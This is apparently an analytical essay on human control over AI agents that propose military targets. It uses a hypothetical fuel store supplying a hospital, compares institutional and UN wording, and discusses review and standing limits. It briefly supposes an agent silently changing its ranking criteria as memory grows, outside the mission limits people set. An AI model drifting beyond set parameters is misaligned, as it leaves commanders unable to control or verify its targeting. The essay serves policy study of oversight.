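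Suppose an agent has spent three weeks looking for ways to weaken the missile force. A named officer, trained on the software, approves or rejects its nominations, and a log records every search. The agent proposes the fuel store. Two days earlier a strike cut the town's power, and the hospital now runs its generators on fuel from the same tanks. The commander would care a great deal about this, but the agent ranks sites only by how much their loss would weaken the missile force. Its nomination doesn't mention the hospital, and the officer approves it. On paper this arrangement satisfies tracing, because a trained person's name is on the approval, but it fails tracking, because the nomination would have gone through whether or not the hospital needed the fuel.

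An armed force could test tracking by changing only one fact in each case. Testers might write 50 cases about fuel stores, then copy each one and add a hospital that depends on the fuel. If the agent nominates 46 of the stores in the originals and 44 in the copies, the hospital has hardly affected it. If the number falls to 3, the agent is responding to something the commander cares about. The testers should then show the target folders to officers. Even if the agent ignores hospitals, the system as a whole can still track them if the officers can see the hospital and reject the target.

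Conversely, a better agent might find the hospital's delivery records and remove the fuel store from its proposed targets unprompted. Its proposals nearly always match what the commander would want. But it combines one company's model, another company's software and months of accumulated memory, and the officer who first approved its use has moved to another post. The new officer trained on an earlier model and doesn't know when this one tends to make mistakes. If the agent then proposes a railway bridge that refugees are crossing, many people will have contributed to the strike, but none will understand the system well enough to answer for it. Article 36 (2025) found a similar gap in a UN draft, which did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects where they use it.

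Tracing a decision to a person is hardest for the targets an agent leaves out, because someone signs for an approved strike but nobody signs for the several hundred sites the agent discards.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. The Israeli officers who lowered Lavender's threshold on slow days made the software respond closely to their superiors' wish for more targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, which would presumably include the claims of the people on the list, but someone would still have to specify those reasons for an engineer.

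### What institutions and governments ask for

Two documents set out the main positions from outside government. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) addresses the weapons talks, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) addresses a separate UN discussion of military AI. The table compares their wording with that of the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO.

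| Who | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | "human judgement and control" | Autonomous weapons |
| Human Rights Watch | "meaningful human control" | "all systems that are used in military operations" |
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| United Kingdom | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets |
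| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Military AI of any kind |

The ICRC's central reason is that judging whether an attack is lawful depends on context and "cannot be delegated to machine processes", as Sari quotes it, though it accepts that machines can do technical tasks. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Its proposals cover only weapons, but the legal reasoning also applies to software that proposes targets. An officer who adopts the software's assessment of a depot without examining it has delegated the same legal judgement to a machine process.

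Human Rights Watch applies the standard directly to target nominations. It argues that militaries field AI before testing it properly, attack too fast to take real precautions and rely on outputs that weaken the judgement the law requires. It concludes that control must cover speed and scale, and keep systems within users' "cognitive capacities". A force that chooses a fast tool can't then use lack of time to excuse poor checks. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until there are adequate rules. Such a moratorium could ban Maven's ranked lists, or only strikes that rest on them without other evidence. Governments already using such tools will resist the broader reading, and might claim that they comply with the narrower one.

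The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that what matters is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Close manual control may not help with that, because a guided missile that steers itself usually follows the commander's intention better than a bomb that someone aims by eye. This standard is close to half of the tracking condition, but it leaves out whether the commander's intentions were well informed. A strike that destroys a fuel store as the commander intended would meet the standard even if nobody had told the commander about the hospital.

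Britain's 2022 policy on military AI allows human involvement through live supervision or through limits that people set beforehand. Sari reports that British delegates told the expert group in 2018 that machines can detect targets without raising the concerns that selecting them would. The yellow box around a launcher is an example of detection. It is less clear whether Britain would count it as detection or selection when an agent proposes a fuel store that nobody had asked about.

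NATO's wording comes from principles that the allies adopted in 2021 to keep people accountable for AI. The principles cover AI in general, so they apply to nomination software whether or not it counts as a weapon. They call for clear human responsibility, traceable and understandable systems, and a way to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. But, like the US directive, they don't specify what a reviewer must know or how long a review should take.

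### Whether the phrase is too vague or too strict

Critics complain that the standard could mean anything and that it would forbid weapons everybody already uses. Both complaints can be fair, because a vague rule may be read strictly or so loosely that it forbids nothing. According to Sari, several delegations in the expert group objected that human judgement and control means different things to different governments and doesn't clearly reflect an existing rule of law.

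The law of war already depends on imprecise words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which commanders apply every day with the help of decades of manuals, legal advice and court cases. "Meaningful" lacks that background, so a better reply to the charge of vagueness is to list what control requires, as the UN drafts have begun to do with limits on targets, area and time. The American word "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", so vagueness is a poor reason to prefer it.

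The complaint that the standard is too strict has better examples. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, since 1980. Some delegates feared that the UN text would also cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. In a 2015 paper, Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that any standard should start from how people control weapons now, since few soldiers have ever known exactly where a shell would land. Supporters of the standard answer that control need not be continuous, because a captain who switches on a Phalanx in open sea knows what it is likely to hit.

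Software that nominates targets should be compared with the analysts and staff officers whose work it takes over, not with missiles. A defender of the software could argue that commanders never controlled those people's individual nominations either, but a commander could ask an analyst why a fuel store was on the list, and the analyst could be embarrassed or disciplined for a mistake. An agent can also give an explanation, but someone has to know whether it reflects how the agent actually chose the target.

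### Whether the UN text covers decision support

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The elements are non-binding material for a possible agreement.

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The wording appears in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Software that only proposes a target doesn't meet this description by itself, because it doesn't engage the target.

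The August 2024 version of the group's draft might have covered AI that proposes targets, because it included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", and proposing a target plainly supports selecting one. According to Sari, that clause was gone by November 2024. SIPRI likewise concluded that the draft would not cover decision-support systems, although some people argue that the group's mandate on "emerging technologies" is wide enough to include them.

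The case is less clear when an agent, an approval screen and a missile form one automated chain. The June 2026 draft excluded any system where the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair explained the corresponding sentence shortly before the report's adoption, saying that a specific group means one that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. Under that explanation, if people name only a class and the system finds the members, the system remains an autonomous weapon. This is close to the distinction the US directive makes for a scattered tank formation.

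An officer who clicks on the fuel store has formally determined a specific target, which would put the chain outside the text's scope. Some delegates objected that a person could exempt almost any system this way by rubber-stamping its proposals. Sari responds by treating selection as the whole process of narrowing down candidates and asking which parts people perform. On that approach, an agent that reduces several hundred sites to three has done much of the selecting. But Sari would keep the exclusion for targets that people determine, which leaves open whether the officer's click counts as determining the target.

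The UN wording is stricter than the American directive in one respect. The chair said the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. If the chain has a setting that skips the officer, the UN text seems to cover the chain even if nobody plans to use that setting, whereas coverage under the directive would depend on whether anyone intended to use it.

Nomination software might also count as a component of a weapon. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" parts, which excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery did not need. EJIL: Talk! argues that the new phrase, "operating together", could include an analytical program whose output feeds an autonomous weapon, and that governments might then have to review the program's legality as they do for weapons. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Either way, the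 argument applies only to software that feeds a weapon able to select and attack targets by itself, so it does not cover an agent that briefs an officer who then sends an aircrew.

### After the November review conference

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report didn't reflect all the progress in the talks but was enough to start negotiations. More than 70 states had backed the elements as a basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research.

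The agreed wording hid disagreement about its purpose. Türkiye accepted the report but stated for the record that its references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Instead, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not commit to making it binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can stop a deal.

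Two more years of talks could still produce something useful on weapons. They are less likely to do so on decision support, because a text that covers more systems would give more governments a reason to object. Many of the safeguards under discussion would still suit an AI agent that proposes targets. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the same expert group, called for understandable interfaces, training and measures against automation bias. A headquarters could adopt these safeguards for its targeting software without waiting for a treaty.

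### Other talks on military AI

Separate initiatives are more relevant to software that proposes targets. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. These exchanges can consider planning and intelligence tools as well as weapons, but they create no duties.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly covers decision support. States that join make a voluntary promise to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Governments have also held the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and a blueprint in Seoul in 2024. A declaration from the 2025 Paris AI summit again addressed human control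 of weapons.

Human Rights Watch credits these efforts with raising awareness, but criticises their abstract language of "responsibility", which it thinks can obscure duties that states already have. The criticism is fair where a document calls for responsible use without naming a checkable practice. In the fuel store example, the better provisions would help the officer understand the agent in general, but even they would not require anyone to show the officer the hospital.

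### Control before the nomination

People can also exert control earlier by setting objectives, permitted classes of target, an area and a time limit. NATO already does some of this at the political level, where its governing council approves the sets of targets that planners may develop. The December 2025 draft asked states to limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. It also sought to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. An agent that gradually changed how it measured importance as its memory grew would break that rule, if the rule applied to agents.

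The ICRC relies on such limits because nobody can intervene after activating a fully autonomous weapon. Whoever activates it must judge in advance every strike it might make, which is realistic only if the mission is narrow. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns a particular object, and that nobody can verify an object the weapon has not yet found. He divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what kinds of object are lawful targets, and establishing that the particular object is one. People can settle the legal category beforehand, but the last step can happen only after the weapon has found the object.

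Sari thinks a machine may lawfully take that step if it is reliable enough. The step is simplest for the Harpy, which homes in on the same radar emissions that define its class of target. A weapon that recognises vehicles from learned features depends on those features matching the legal category. But where people can check more reliably than the machine, and have time, he argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires them to. Operators may be unable to contact a drone under jamming, but staff at headquarters can see a proposed target, such as a fuel store, on a screen, so the duty usually favours reviewing nominations individually.

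Earlier control works better for some targets than others. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because these are unlikely to become civilian before the strike. By contrast, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers. A depot that hides launchers can also return to civilian use. Suppose a commander approves such depots as a class, and each has a 2 per cent chance per day of becoming purely civilian again. The chance that a given depot has done so is 2 per cent after one day, about 13 per cent after a week and about 45 per cent after 30 days. An agent that runs continuously under the same instructions would keep nominating depots from this class as more of them returned to civilian use, unless it checked each one again.

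A commander could therefore let an agent nominate launchers under standing limits, with a fairly quick check of each one, but require a full review of each depot and fuel store. The commander would also need to set an expiry date on the instructions, so that someone has to reconsider them.

Reviewing each proposed target doesn't cover the sites that the agent discards. People can control which sites it discards only by setting criteria beforehand and inspecting a sample afterwards.
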